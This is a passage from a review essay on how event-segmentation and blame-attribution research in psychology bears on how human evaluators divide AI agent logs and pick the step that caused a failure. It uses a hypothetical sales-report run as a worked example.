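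The four phases of the sales run end at steps 10, 20, 36 and 40. The first term is 10²/2 = 50, and the gaps of 10, 16 and 4 steps add 25, 64 and 4. The total is 143, so the chance distance D is 143/40, or about 3.6 steps. (Counting only whole steps gives 3.45.) Suppose the same evaluator divides the run again at a coarser grain and marks steps 21 and 38. These are one and two steps from the nearest phase boundary, an average of 1.5. Hard and colleagues score the match by subtracting the observed distance from the chance distance and dividing the result by the chance distance. Here the score is (3.575 − 1.5)/3.575, or 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The students in their study averaged 0.63 for coarse boundaries compared with middle-grain ones, and 0.53 for middle-grain boundaries compared with fine ones.

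The baseline matters most when someone marks many boundaries. If the evaluator had marked every second step, D would be only about half a step, so closeness to a boundary would mean very little. The same calculation can compare two evaluators, with one's boundaries as p₁, …, pₙ and the other's as the points to test. It would count near misses as partial agreement, unlike kappa as used by the teams that label agent runs.

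### Prediction and its rivals

Event segmentation theory, which Zacks and several colleagues set out in 2007, is the most influential explanation of why boundaries fall where they do. According to the theory, an observer maintains an event model, a mental description of what is happening now. The model combines what the observer sees with general knowledge of similar events. The observer uses it to predict what will happen next, and the predictions are mostly right while the event continues. When the actor completes something, the next action is harder to predict, so the errors increase. Once the errors are large enough, the observer replaces the model with a new one, relying more than usual on what they see at that moment, and experiences the change as a boundary.

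*A Goal Bias in Action* (Levine, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with someone washing dishes. Once the person has put soap on a sponge and picked up a dirty dish, it is easy to predict what they will do next. When the dish is clean, prediction is harder, because they might take another dish or a glass, or do something else. The paper also reviews earlier experiments that support the theory, in which people predicted an activity better within events than across boundaries.

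The theory implies that a reader of the sales run should perceive a boundary at step 11, where the agent switches to checking, but not at step 6, where it misreads the column. A reader who has watched the agent open one spreadsheet after another will expect more of the same, so the switch should be surprising. But a reader who shares the agent's assumption that the figures are in euros won't be surprised by the misreading, and the origin of the fault will go unnoticed in the middle of an event called "collecting the data". This is an inference from the theory, but it fits the long delays that Hu and colleagues found before errors became apparent.

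But surprise may not be necessary for a boundary. Walking through a doorway is a classic way to produce one in experiments, yet people aren't surprised by the room behind their own front door. Shim, Mugisho and colleagues make this point in *Generating event boundaries in memory without prediction error*, then test it with boundaries that participants could see coming. Participants saw lists of 36 unrelated images, divided into segments of five to seven, and had to say whether each image had already appeared in the current segment. In one condition, a clock hand always showed how many images were left before the next segment. In the other, the hand appeared only when a new segment had begun. Afterwards, participants saw pairs of images and judged which had come first.

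Participants judged the order of two images better when both came from the same segment than when a boundary separated them, although the images were equally far apart in the list. The advantage was about as large for predictable boundaries (95% confidence interval 3 to 12 percentage points) as for unpredictable ones (1 to 11 points). Shim and colleagues attribute it to working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep actively in mind. Participants could stop tracking the old images at each new segment, and on this account a boundary is when people drop recent information that no longer matters to what they are doing. In a further experiment, every segment had six images, so even its length was predictable. The boundaries affected memory for order when participants had to track repeats within a segment, but not when their task was unrelated to segments.

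The results show that a boundary can form in memory without surprise. But participants saw lists of random images with no plot and did not press a button to mark events, so prediction error could still explain most of the boundaries that people mark in a film. Surprise also seems to have had some effect, since participants responded more slowly to the first image of a segment, by 10 to 60 milliseconds when they could predict the boundary and by 50 to 100 milliseconds when they couldn't.

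If the working-memory account is right, what an evaluator remembers from a log depends on the question they have in mind. An evaluator who is checking currencies throughout the run has a reason to remember the column heading after step 10, while one who checks each phase separately may forget it when the gathering phase ends.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of change leads people to mark a boundary. In films, boundaries coincide with movement. Hard and colleagues measured how much the picture changed from one second to the next and found the largest changes at coarse boundaries. A log contains no movement, so if boundaries depended on movement alone, the research on films would be of little use for studying logs.

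Sun and McDougle (2025) found in *Dissociating low-level visual features from high-level event structure in action segmentation* that movement is only part of the explanation. They used twenty animations of a simple figure performing a single action, such as a golf swing. Ninety-eight observers chose the frame that best divided each action into two steps. Other people then watched each animation twice and reported whether the second showing contained a tiny pause. Their detection rate was 15 percentage points lower for pauses at the boundary frame than for pauses before or after it. In later experiments, such effects were strongest when viewers could recognise the action, and weaker when Sun and McDougle distorted the figure but kept its low-level visual features. Knowledge of how the action is structured therefore seems to contribute too.

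Changes of goal are the most obvious candidate for what people notice besides movement. In *People can reliably detect action changes and goal changes during naturalistic perception*, Su and Swallow (2024) found that untrained viewers agree about when an actor's goal changes, and that visual change and contact with objects don't explain their answers. The goal changes that viewers marked were associated with event boundaries even after Su and Swallow accounted for visual features. In the slideshows that Hard and colleagues made from their films, coarse boundaries held people's attention longer than physical change could explain, but fine boundaries had no clear effect beyond that of physical change. These findings are fairly encouraging for dividing logs into events, at least the larger ones. An agent's written reasoning may even make a change of goal easier to spot than in a film, provided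 the agent then does what it wrote.

### Attention and memory at boundaries

Before segmenting any films, Hard and colleagues' students clicked through one of them as a series of stills, one for each second, at their own pace. They knew only that they would have to recall the actions later. They spent longer on the stills they later marked as boundaries, and longest on the coarse ones (about 1.0 second, against an average of 0.8). Their looking time began to rise about three stills before a boundary, while the picture began to change more only one still before, so they seem to have anticipated that an action was about to finish. They also seem to have divided the activity without being told to. Brain imaging studies described by Zacks also suggest that people do this, because brain activity in several regions rose briefly at event boundaries while people simply watched.

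Students who looked longer at coarse boundaries recalled more actions (r = 0.46), although total looking time didn't reliably predict recall. A second experiment supports this less clearly. Half of its forty participants saw the stills in scrambled order, and the correlation was no longer reliable once Hard and colleagues took the order into account.

People look longer at boundaries, yet in Sun and McDougle's experiments they miss small disruptions there. Moving from one event to the next may take up attention that viewers would otherwise give to details. The tasks also differed. Hard and colleagues' students controlled the pace, as a person reading a log does, but Sun and McDougle's viewers did not. It is therefore hard to say whether an evaluator would be more likely or less likely to catch a small error in the first step of a new phase.

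Event boundaries also affect how people connect things in memory. *Events shape long-term memory for story information* (Smith, Kurby and Bailey, 2023) reports that people reading stories link information from the same event more strongly than information from different events. The misread column at step 6 and the warning at step 14 belong to different phases of the sales run, so an evaluator might remember both and still be slow to see that one explains the other. They can go back and check the open log, but only if they think the two may be related.

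Evaluators will probably differ in how well they keep track of an agent's run. Güler and Günseli (2026), in *The mosaic of experience*, review evidence that people with a larger working-memory capacity divide activity more like the rest of the group and recall more of it. They also describe an experiment in which a demanding second task during viewing reduced the usual memory advantage of event boundaries. But, as they point out, few studies have manipulated attention directly, so much of the evidence comes from comparing groups that also differ in other ways.

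### Beginnings are harder to place than endings

To blame a step, an evaluator must find the moment when something began to go wrong. Three studies by Levine and colleagues suggest that people find beginnings harder to locate than endings. All three used a silent video, just under three minutes long, of the figure skater Michelle Kwan's short programme at the 1998 Olympics.

For the first study, Levine and colleagues recruited ten skating coaches with an average of 18 years' experience. The coaches named each action sequence they saw and marked the frames where it began and ended. They could pause, rewind and replay the video. All ten named the same six sequences. Eight also named a spiral sequence, and five named a passage of footwork. Levine and colleagues then measured the time between the earliest and latest marks for each beginning and ending.

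| Sequence | Spread of beginnings (seconds) | Spread of endings (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Triple flip | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Flying sit spin | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Double axel | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Triple Lutz, double toe | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Spin combination | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Layback spin | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Average | 3.28 | 1.85 |

For every sequence except the layback spin, the coaches agreed more closely on the ending than on the beginning. Six sequences from one routine are a small sample, and one coach with unusual marks can widen a range a lot. Still, the disagreement is striking for experts who could rewind. Their marks for the beginning of the double axel were spread over 3.8 seconds, longer than the jump's average duration of 2.6 seconds.

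The end of an event is often easier to identify than its beginning. A jump ends at the landing, for example, but its start could be placed at the take-off or at the approach. Su and Swallow describe a similar problem with someone preparing breakfast. One observer may see a new goal when the person starts walking towards the cereal, and another only when the person touches the box. Both observers have understood the goal but would mark different moments.

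The second study used the button-press task with the coarse instruction. Twenty-five other skating experts and 46 novices did the task in a single pass through the video, which half of the novices had already seen once. On average, the experts' presses matched 5.6 of the six endings that the coaches had marked, but only 3.9 of the six beginnings. Across all groups, the averages were 4.9 endings and 3.0 beginnings. Because the coaches had disagreed more about beginnings, Levine and colleagues accepted presses over a longer stretch of time for them, which should have made beginnings easier to hit by chance. Of the experts' presses, 69% fell on a beginning or an ending, compared with 50% for novices who were new to the video. A single earlier viewing made no reliable difference.

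However, live viewing may favour endings because a viewer often can't tell that a jump has begun until it is under way, and by then a press may come too late to count. The coaches in the first study didn't have this problem, and their situation is closer to that of an evaluator with a log.

In the third study, 24 new novices watched the video backwards, so that every landing became a beginning. Levine and colleagues expected the preference for endings to disappear, but it didn't. They counted presses within three seconds of video for each beginning and each ending, and compared the results with those of novices who had seen the video forwards. Across the two groups, viewers marked 4.6 of the six endings and 2.4 of the beginnings, with no reliable difference between the groups. Most of those who saw the reversed video didn't notice anything wrong until the last few seconds, if at all. People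 apparently respond to whatever looks like the completion of an action rather than to a particular cue such as a blade hitting the ice. The preference could still be partly specific to skating, where a good landing matters a lot, and Levine and colleagues call for studies of less constrained activities.

The origin of a fault is a beginning, so it may be harder to mark than the moment when the failure is complete. This inference from figure skating may not hold for agent runs, because the coaches marked the beginnings of things that Kwan meant to do. An agent doesn't mean to misread a column, and the misreading happens inside an ordinary action, such as opening a spreadsheet. That moment could be even harder to find than the start of a jump, or it could be easy once the reader knows what to look for.

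The coaches disagreed widely about when sequences began, but nothing in the first study shows that they placed the beginnings too late. Their disagreement therefore can't explain why Shen and colleagues' reader tended to mark steps late.

It is also unclear whether people see a software agent as having goals. Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people watched somebody hop from one object to another and later noticed a change in the destination more often than a change in the starting point. There was no such difference when a pen rolled from one object to another. Agents write about their plans in ordinary language, which may lead readers to treat them more like the person than the pen, but that needs testing.

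Existing data may allow a direct test of the inference, because the Fine-MFA annotators marked intervals rather than single steps. If their separate answers are available, one could check whether they disagreed more about where the intervals started than where they ended.

### From films to logs

An evaluator reads a log, can scroll back through it, and receives it already cut into numbered steps. Most segmentation experiments had none of these features, but there is some evidence on each.

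Reading seems to be the smallest obstacle, because people also agree about event boundaries in written stories. Michelmann and colleagues' main experiment suggests that the words alone carry much of the necessary information. They gave GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, transcripts of three spoken stories and told it to copy each one, starting a new line whenever one event ended and another began. They then compared its boundaries with a consensus, the moments at which enough listeners had pressed a button to mark a boundary. On average, the model's boundaries were closer to this consensus than those of individual listeners, even though the model had only the text and not the voice.

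In the shortest story, the model and the human consensus differed at about a quarter of the sentence breaks. In the two longer stories, the model marked many more events than the consensus contained (88 against 43, and 139 against 30), partly because a consensus leaves out boundaries that only a few people notice. The ten people who segmented the second of these stories marked an average of 72.5 boundaries each.

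Stories are easier to follow than logs. A storyteller leaves out whatever doesn't matter and signals a new scene with phrases such as "an hour later". A log includes every tool's output, and an agent may try the same command eight times with small variations. Readers may disagree about whether that is one event or eight. They could therefore agree less about where events begin and end in logs than in stories, particularly when dividing them into small events.

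People who are free to go back still disagree, as the skating coaches show. Lee and Chen's 28 observers watched short films in full before marking boundaries, and could rewatch them as often as they liked. They still differed enough for Lee and Chen to sort the boundaries into weak, moderate and strong. The study limited the number of segments (6 to 12 for a film of 2 minutes 18 seconds), so it can't show how many boundaries people choose when they are free to go back.

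The 205 listeners in Michelmann and colleagues' data segmented their story twice. They marked an average of 26.4 boundaries the first time and 24.5 the second, and the consensus contained 19 boundaries the first time and 20 the second. If boundaries depended on surprise alone, many should have disappeared once the listeners knew what was coming. The divisions a reader makes on first reading a log may therefore last through later readings, even after the reader has learned where the run went wrong.

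The biggest difference between a log and a film is that the log has numbered steps. Film viewers can press the button at any moment, but an evaluator will normally place a boundary between two steps. This makes measurement easier, and Michelmann and colleagues did something similar when they moved each button press to the nearest break between sentences. But it also means that coarse boundaries line up with the edges of steps automatically, so their alignment isn't evidence that readers see a hierarchy in the log. To test for one, researchers would have to ask the same people for both coarse and fine divisions, as Newtson's successors did with films.

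The numbering might also lead readers to treat each numbered entry as an event. It can also make annotators seem to disagree when they don't. In the travel-planning run where one model output became steps 73 to 77, two annotators who blamed steps 73 and 76 would count as disagreeing, even if both meant the same decision. This could account for some of the disagreement about faulty steps. Researchers could find out how much by having annotators divide a run into events before they look for the fault, then counting how often two people who chose different steps had chosen the same event.

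## Fine and coarse division, and what observers conclude about the actor

An evaluator who reads a log line by line may form a different opinion of the agent than one who reads it as four phases. Newtson's 1973 experiments suggested that people who divide behaviour finely are more inclined to attribute it to the actor's character, and that an unexpected act makes people divide more finely. If both findings hold for logs, evaluators may divide a strange run more finely and so blame the model for something that a tool or an instruction caused. None of the experiments behind this argument used an agent's log, and some later results are evidence against the argument.

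Psychologists call an explanation dispositional if it appeals to something lasting about the actor, and situational if it appeals to the circumstances. In one questionnaire, Newtson asked viewers to imagine that the person they had watched had failed to solve an arithmetic problem, and to choose between two explanations: the person was poor at arithmetic, or the problem was very hard. For an agent, the corresponding choice is between a tendency of the model, such as carelessness about units, and something outside the model, such as a misleading tool result.

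### Newtson's experiments on grain

Newtson summarised the 1973 work in a report for the US Army, *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance* (Newtson, 1977). In one experiment, he told some viewers to divide the behaviour finely and others coarsely. The fine dividers were more confident in their judgments of the actor, made more differentiated judgments and gave more dispositional explanations. Newtson had predicted this because he thought people who divide behaviour into more units take in more information about the actor.

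In the other experiment, viewers watched a film of someone assembling a model of a molecule. One version included an extra 30 seconds in which the actor did something unexpected. People who saw that version divided the rest of the film more finely. Newtson had expected them to do this to understand the actor better.

Wilder returned to predictability in 1978 and found that the number of units people marked correlated with dispositional explanations. This fits Newtson's account, but the correlation doesn't show what caused what. Viewers who already think an actor is peculiar may watch more closely and so mark more units. Unpredictable behaviour could also increase both the number of units and the dispositional explanations, without either affecting the other. Newtson's 1973 instructions largely avoid these problems because he, not the viewers, decided who would divide finely.

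Lasting differences between people could also produce such a correlation. In another experiment in the Army report, 57 students divided eight short films into units, then did so again five weeks later. Those who marked many units in one film tended to mark many in the others (the correlations averaged between 0.69 and 0.79, depending on the instructions), and the students' counts were fairly stable over the five weeks (0.63 to 0.85). People therefore seem to have a characteristic rate. If those with a high rate also favour dispositional explanations, the two measures will correlate even if grain has no influence on judgment. Newtson gave the students three personality questionnaires, but none was consistently related to the number of units they marked.

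The report also contains a result that doesn't fit the 1973 findings well. Sixty men watched a film of someone trying to build a tower from a construction toy within three minutes. Newtson promised some of them $2 if the builder succeeded, promised others 25 cents, and offered the rest nothing. The builder failed, and the viewers then described him and predicted how well he would do on later tasks.

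| Reward if the builder succeeded | Average units marked | Predicted later performance (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.53 | 4.84 |
| 25 cents | 22.22 | 5.78 |
| $2 | 12.17 | 4.56 |

Viewers with $2 at stake marked about 40% fewer units than those with nothing at stake. If fewer units meant less information about the actor, their impressions should have been weaker or less confident, but Newtson found no difference in strength or confidence. The predictions did differ, but the differences did not correspond to the number of units. He concluded that the relation between dividing behaviour and drawing conclusions from it is "an indirect one". With about twenty men in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the money may have influenced impressions in a way that hid one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that anything that changes how finely viewers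 divide behaviour will also change how they judge the actor.

In a further experiment, fifty-five students divided two films, some while counting backwards and some while hearing bursts of noise. They also answered questions like the one about arithmetic, which could have helped to settle the matter, but Newtson reports only how many units they marked and how much they remembered. The average was about 45 units without the noise and 35 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting backwards hardly changed the number of units, but it lowered scores on a memory test from 65% to 56%. If the same holds for logs, a distracted evaluator could divide a run normally and still remember less of it.

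No large modern study seems to have replicated the 1973 link between grain and dispositional explanation. This is a serious gap because the rest of the argument depends on that link.

### Judging archers

The Army wanted to know whether observers could assess a trainee's performance accurately. Newtson chose archery because an instructor had long-term records of how often each archer hit the target. Fifty-eight people watched films of archers from the side, with the target out of view, and pressed a button whenever an archer completed a step in shooting an arrow. They then rated each archer's skill. Newtson analysed the ratings of only four archers, two very good and two very poor, because the observers couldn't reliably tell the intermediate ones apart.

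He measured one kind of accuracy by correlating each observer's four ratings with the archers' true skill levels. The average correlation was 0.52. Observers did somewhat better if they had a wide range of grain, meaning they marked many more units when told to divide finely than when told to divide coarsely. The correlation between range and accuracy was 0.28, so range accounted for about 8% of the differences in accuracy.

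Newtson took this as a sign that flexible observers judge better, but the result can't separate flexibility from a talent for fine division. Range correlated 0.92 with the number of units people marked under the fine instruction, and only 0.08 with the number they marked under the coarse one. Observers with a wide range were therefore mostly those who marked very many small actions when told to.

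Newtson next tested whether the moments that observers pick out contain the information they need. He took stills from the films at the boundaries that the most accurate observers had marked, and kept each still on screen until the next boundary. New viewers judged the archers about as well from these stills as the original observers had from the full films (average correlations of 0.51 and 0.52). But the best quarter of the original observers had averaged 0.90, and seeing the moments they had marked didn't raise the new viewers to that level. Part of their lead was presumably luck, since Newtson had selected them for their high scores. He concluded that picking out the right moments is necessary for accurate judgment but not sufficient, and called the whole project's conclusions "highly speculative".

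In an earlier experiment in the series, 21 people watched films from which Newtson had cut fractions of a second, and they noticed the cuts more often at boundaries than between them. This seems to contradict Sun and McDougle's finding that viewers miss tiny pauses at boundaries, but both results may hold, because a cut at a boundary can remove a large change in the actor's position, while a pause removes nothing.

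The archery experiments can't show whether fine division helps people find the cause of a failure. The observers judged skill, which is a disposition, and had no other possible cause, such as a faulty bow, to consider. An observer could rank the archers perfectly by skill and still be poor at deciding whether a particular miss was the archer's fault.

Research on memory suggests that second task may be difficult. Lassiter, Stone and Rogers (1988), in *Memorial consequences of variation in behavior perception*, found that people who divided a film finely remembered more details of what the actor did, while people who divided it coarsely remembered more details that weren't part of the action. Fine division may therefore leave an observer knowing more about the actor but less about the surroundings, where a situational cause would be.

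It is hard to say what counts as the surroundings in a log. A tool's output is part of a numbered step, so a reader going entry by entry might remember it well. An instruction that appears once, before the first step, is more likely to be the kind of detail that fine dividers forget.

### Dividing human behaviour for a machine

How finely people divide an action also depends on what they believe about the minds involved. Killingsworth, Saylor and Levin (2011), in *Analyzing Action for Agents with Varying Cognitive Capacities*, showed twenty students two films, each less than a minute long, of a woman tidying a room. The students divided each film into the segments that a particular observer would understand most easily. One observer was an 18-year-old named John, and the other was a machine, described to half the students as a computer system and to the other half as a robot called OSCAR.

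The students marked an average of 4.50 boundaries for the person and 9.01 for the machine. Giving the robot a name and calling it "him" made no difference. The boundaries for the person were closer to the moments when the woman completed a goal, while those for the machine were closer to her body movements. The difference for goals is partly automatic, because anyone who marks twice as many boundaries must put many of the extra ones between completed goals.

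In a second experiment, sixteen students read about one of two robots that looked identical. One robot reached for the same object as a person even after the object had moved, and predicted correctly that someone would look for a ball where they had last seen it. The other robot failed such tests. Students marked more boundaries in films of the robot that failed than in films of a person, but about as many for the robot that passed. They still rated the successful robot low on identifying people's intentions (3.25 out of 7, against 6.31 for a person), though they rated its ability to recognise objects much closer to a person's. The demonstrations changed how students divided the films without convincing them that the robot understood intentions. The result needs repeating because there were so few students.

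The experiments don't show that people divide a machine's behaviour more finely than a person's, because the actors in the films were human and the machine was only an imagined audience. A closer test for AI agents would be to give all readers the same log and tell half of them that a human contractor had done the work.

Zacks (2004), in *Using movement and intentions to understand simple events*, comes closer to that test because the viewers' beliefs about the actor varied. As Killingsworth and colleagues describe the study, people watched shapes moving at random on a screen. Those who believed the movements represented people in a room marked fewer boundaries than those who knew the movements were random. Movement predicted boundaries in every condition, but more strongly for random animations than for those based on a person's goal-directed activity. A reader who can't see what an agent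 is trying to do might likewise rely on surface changes in the log, such as a switch from one tool to another.

These results complicate Newtson's account, because people who see behaviour as intentional divide it into larger units, yet Newtson's fine dividers gave more dispositional explanations. The findings are compatible if intention and disposition are different things. We learn little about someone's character from seeing them reach for a cup, though the action is intentional. Calling a model "erratic" is a judgment about its disposition, but it doesn't attribute any purpose to the model.

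### From a surprising run to blame for the model

Suppose the sales agent deletes its half-finished table at step 25 and starts again because a tool has just timed out, and an instruction at the beginning of the run requires it to rebuild any file after a timeout. According to the argument, the deletion surprises an evaluator, who then examines the following steps one at a time, notices every hesitation and repeated command, and decides that the model is unreliable. A developer who accepts this verdict may switch to another model, which will follow the same instruction and delete its table too.

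The argument assumes that surprising behaviour makes evaluators divide a run more finely. Newtson's molecule film directly supports this assumption, which also fits the theory of Zacks and colleagues that people mark boundaries when their predictions fail. But the film contained only one kind of surprise, and its viewers had no stake in the actor's success. Evaluators often read strange runs because something important went wrong. In the experiment with the $2 reward, higher stakes made viewers divide more coarsely, so surprise and stakes could have opposite effects on an evaluator. The numbered steps of a log may also determine how finely some readers divide the run, whatever they feel about it.

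The argument also depends on finer division causing dispositional judgments. Newtson's 1973 instructions are the best evidence for this, because Wilder's correlation can't show which one causes the other. But the instructions may have changed more than how finely observers divided the behavior. Someone who has to find the smallest meaningful actions must watch the actor closely, and close attention alone might change the judgment. According to *Illusory causation* (2002), people tend to attribute too much causal influence to whatever holds their attention. The paper's four studies suggest that an observer's point of view affects which information they take in from an interaction, which in turn affects whom they see as responsible. This supports Newtson's general idea that perception shapes attribution, but the studies varied point of view, not how finely observers divided the interaction.

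If dispositional judgments depend on attention, evaluators reading a log may make them however finely they divide the run. The agent's thoughts and actions appear in every step, so the agent is prominent throughout, whereas the instruction about timeouts appears once. An evaluator who divides the run into four phases would be nearly as likely to overlook the instruction as one who reads every entry separately.

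Even if both premises are true, research on people gives a reason to doubt the conclusion. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* reviews studies in which observers looked for situational causes when behaviour seemed out of character. For example, they put bad behaviour down to something like stress or drink when they liked the person, and to the person's character when they didn't. By analogy, an evaluator who trusts a model may look for a broken tool after a strange deletion, while one who distrusts it may see the deletion as typical. The same surprising action would then lead to opposite verdicts, depending on the model's reputation.

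This objection is strongest for models that evaluators know well. Someone reading the first run of a new model has little basis for calling anything out of character, and may treat an odd act as evidence of what the model is like. Newtson's viewers were probably in a similar position, since they judged a stranger from a few minutes of film.

Evaluators might also blame the model too readily for reasons unrelated to event segmentation. Correspondence bias is the tendency to infer a person's disposition from behaviour that the situation could explain. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) describe several rival accounts of it. One is that people infer traits automatically and often don't make the effort to correct for the situation. Another is that observers don't know enough about the situation. The bias has better support than the link with grain. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*,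 an entry in an online record of replications, lists a successful 2018 replication of a study in which people inferred a writer's attitude partly from an essay written under social constraints.

Lack of knowledge about the situation is an especially plausible explanation in the case of agent runs, because the logs can be incomplete, as those in Who&When are. If the log omits the instruction about timeouts, even a careful reader has little choice but to attribute the deletion to the model. Hutter and Pradel's participants missed most of the bugs when they used raw logs. They also had trouble with causes outside the model, though the study doesn't show whether they blamed the model instead.

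The explanations have different remedies. Showing evaluators the full instructions should help if they lack information, but it may do little if fine division draws their attention away from the instructions. Researchers could test the explanations by collecting runs that failed because of a known fault in a tool or an instruction, and adding a harmless but unexpected act to half of them. Some evaluators would divide the runs as they liked, and others would use a fixed coarse grain. If Newtson's account applies to agents, the unexpected act should make the first group blame the model more often and affect the second much less. If it affects both groups equally, the cause is probably something other than grain.

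## Which event in a chain of causes gets the blame

An evaluator who decides that the model was at fault, and not a tool or an instruction, still has to choose which step to blame. Psychologists have studied a similar choice since the 1980s by describing a few events that led to a bad outcome and asking people which one was the cause, or who deserves the blame. People sometimes favour the first event and sometimes the last, depending largely on how the events are connected. Most of this research used short stories and games. Only a few of the studies involve AI, and those that examined real agent runs weren't designed to test the psychological findings.

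### Causal and temporal chains

In a causal chain, each event depends on the one before it. In a temporal chain, the events are independent but jointly produce the outcome. *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) uses a row of falling dominoes as an example of a causal chain and a family's overfed fish as an example of a temporal chain. The mother feeds the fish in the morning, the children in the afternoon and the father in the evening, and it dies from the combined amount of food.

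Reuter and colleagues also require that someone who knows about the earlier events in a causal chain would expect the last one. This rules out what they call opportunity chains, in which an earlier event only makes a later one possible. An example is a man lighting a fire in a forest and a gust of wind then spreading the smoke.

The sales run is partly a causal chain and partly an opportunity chain. After the agent read dollars as euros at step 6, the wrong totals in steps 21 to 36 followed almost automatically. The misreading also caused the mismatch that triggered the warning at step 14, but someone who had seen only step 6 would not expect the agent to dismiss that warning.

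A pure temporal chain is less likely in a single agent's run than when several agents work separately, because a single agent's model usually rereads the earlier steps before it chooses the next. Suppose one agent writes dates with the day first, another writes them with the month first, and a program can merge their files only if the formats match. Neither agent sees the other's choice, and the merge fails, although either format would have worked if both had used it.

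### Preferences for the first event and for the last

In 1987, Wells, Taylor and Turtle described a man who arrived late because of a series of events, each of which led to the next. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and colleagues report in *Rational Order Effects in Responsibility Attributions* that people rated the earliest event as a greater cause of his lateness than any later event.

*Relative importance of prior and immediate events* describes two experiments on the same preference, which it calls a causal primacy effect. In the first, 170 undergraduates judged how much team members had contributed to a success or failure. They gave more weight to those who started solving the problem than to those who finished. In the second, 206 undergraduates rated the causes of four life events and again gave more weight to the earlier causes. The effect came from the events' causal order, not merely their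 order in time. It also appeared only when the events were about equally relevant to the outcome, so there is no reason to expect evaluators to blame the first step of a run just because it came first.

The best-known evidence for the opposite preference, for blaming the later event, is Miller and Gunasegaram's 1990 coin game. *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations* (Segura and McCloy, 2003) reproduces the story. Jones and Cooper each toss a coin, and each wins £1,000 if the coins match. Jones tosses heads, then Cooper tosses tails. According to Gerstenberg and colleagues, 92% of participants thought the first player was more likely to blame the second than the other way round. Neither player could control how his coin landed, and the mismatch depended equally on both tosses.

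Miller and Gunasegaram asked about the players' feelings, and participants may not have blamed Cooper themselves. Other studies have found smaller majorities. In *Counterfactual Thinking*, Walsh and Byrne (2004) ran three experiments with about 150 students each, using a similar game with playing cards. Depending on the version, 59% to 74% expected the first player to blame the second more, 6% to 14% expected the reverse, and the rest chose neither.

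Walsh and Byrne also asked students to complete a sentence about how the players could have won. When they reworded the rule for winning without changing which cards won, more students imagined a different card for the first player (40%) than for the second (24%). The students still expected the second player to get the blame. For agent runs, this suggests that "Which step would you change?" and "Which step do you blame?" are separate questions. The definition of a decisive error uses the first question, but an annotator who finds it hard to imagine the corrected run may answer the second.

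The preference for the last event is weaker when the events don't form an obvious sequence. Segura and McCloy told 132 students about Maria, who did some unrelated chores and then had a car accident, and asked which chore she could have skipped to avoid it. With three chores, the last was not reliably more popular than the others. With six, it was clearly more popular than only two of the others. With nine, 26% chose the last, and no other chore got more than 10%. The students were imagining how the accident could have been avoided rather than assigning blame, and a typical agent run has far more than nine steps.

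People also seem to treat opportunity chains differently. Reuter and colleagues cite experiments by McClure and others in which people named the later event as the cause when both events were physical, but named both events when they were human actions. If evaluators see an agent's steps as similar to human actions, many may want to blame both step 6 and step 14, but they can't do so on a form with room for only one step number.

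### Spellman's model

Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, proposed that in both causal and temporal chains, people judge how much each event changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened, and divide responsibility in proportion. If Pᵢ is the chance of success after event i, then in a failure the event's contribution is Pᵢ₋₁ − Pᵢ, and its share of the responsibility is that contribution divided by the total drop in the chance of success.

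In the coin game, the chance of winning is 50% before anyone plays and still 50% after Jones tosses heads, because Cooper's coin may match. It falls to zero when Cooper tosses tails, so Cooper gets all the blame. With dominoes, once the first tile falls, the rest are almost certain to follow, so the blame goes to whatever knocked over the first tile.

Spellman supported the rule with four experiments on college students. Gerstenberg and colleagues describe one about a game show in which Allen and then Barry each perform a task, and the team wins if Barry succeeds. Barry has a 90% chance of success if Allen does well, because he then gets an easy task, and a 10% chance if Allen does badly, because he gets a hard one. If Allen is equally likely to do well or badly, the team starts with a 50% chance of winning. That chance drops to 10% when Allen does badly and to zero when Barry then fails.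 Allen's failure accounts for 40 of the 50 percentage points lost, so he gets 80% of the blame under the rule, although Barry acted last. Students' ratings closely followed such changes in probability.

Walsh and Byrne's card games also provide a test of Spellman's rule, although they weren't designed as one. In the first two experiments, the first player's card left the chance of winning at 50%. In the third, the players won if either of them picked a red card, so the first player's black card lowered their chances from 75% to 50%, and the second player's black card lowered them to zero. By Spellman's rule, the first player should now get a third of the blame instead of none. The share of students who expected the second player to blame the first did rise, but only from between 6% and 10% to between 10% and 14%, a much smaller shift than the rule suggests.

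### The model applied to the sales run

The table applies Spellman's rule to two versions of the sales run, using invented probabilities. In the first, the agent's checks often miss a wrong currency. In the second, a reliable check catches most such errors, so a misread column does little damage unless the agent dismisses the warning.

| Point in the run | Chance of success, weak checks | Share of blame | Chance of success, reliable check | Share of blame |
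|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | | 0.80 | |
| After step 6 (misread column) | 0.35 | 56% | 0.70 | 12.5% |
| After step 14 (dismissed warning) | 0.10 | 31% | 0.10 | 75% |
| After step 38 (email) | 0 | 12.5% | 0 | 12.5% |

Step 6 is the earliest decisive error in both versions, because reading the column correctly there would have saved the table. It gets most of the blame when the checks are weak, but a reliable check shifts most of the blame to step 14. The shift happens when the chance of success after step 6 rises above 45%, the midpoint between 80% and 10%.

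A developer who adds a better check to an agent could therefore change where people place the fault, even if the agent still misreads columns as it did before. An annotator who follows intuition would mark step 6 in the old runs and step 14 in the new ones. The developer might then wrongly conclude that the agent has become better at reading spreadsheets and worse at checking them.

Shen and colleagues' measure of responsibility uses the same subtraction, but with measured probabilities. Spellman's rule uses what observers believe, which may differ greatly from the agent's real chances of success. A reader who doesn't notice the dollar column will think the run is going well after step 6. The warning may worry them until the agent explains it away, and the email will look like a success. Nearly all of the drop in this reader's estimate comes with the complaint at step 40. When they then look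 back for the step to blame, a dismissed warning looks more suspicious than an ordinary step like opening a spreadsheet. The rule can therefore predict late blame even when the largest real drop came early.

Shen and colleagues' data are consistent with this. The largest drop in the agent's chance of success came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and their human reader usually marked a later step. They also measured that chance just before and after ten of the steps the reader marked, and found no drop at five. But the reader was looking for the first mistake and never estimated any probabilities. A proper test would have readers rate the chance of success after every step, then compare the step they blame with the largest drop in their own ratings.

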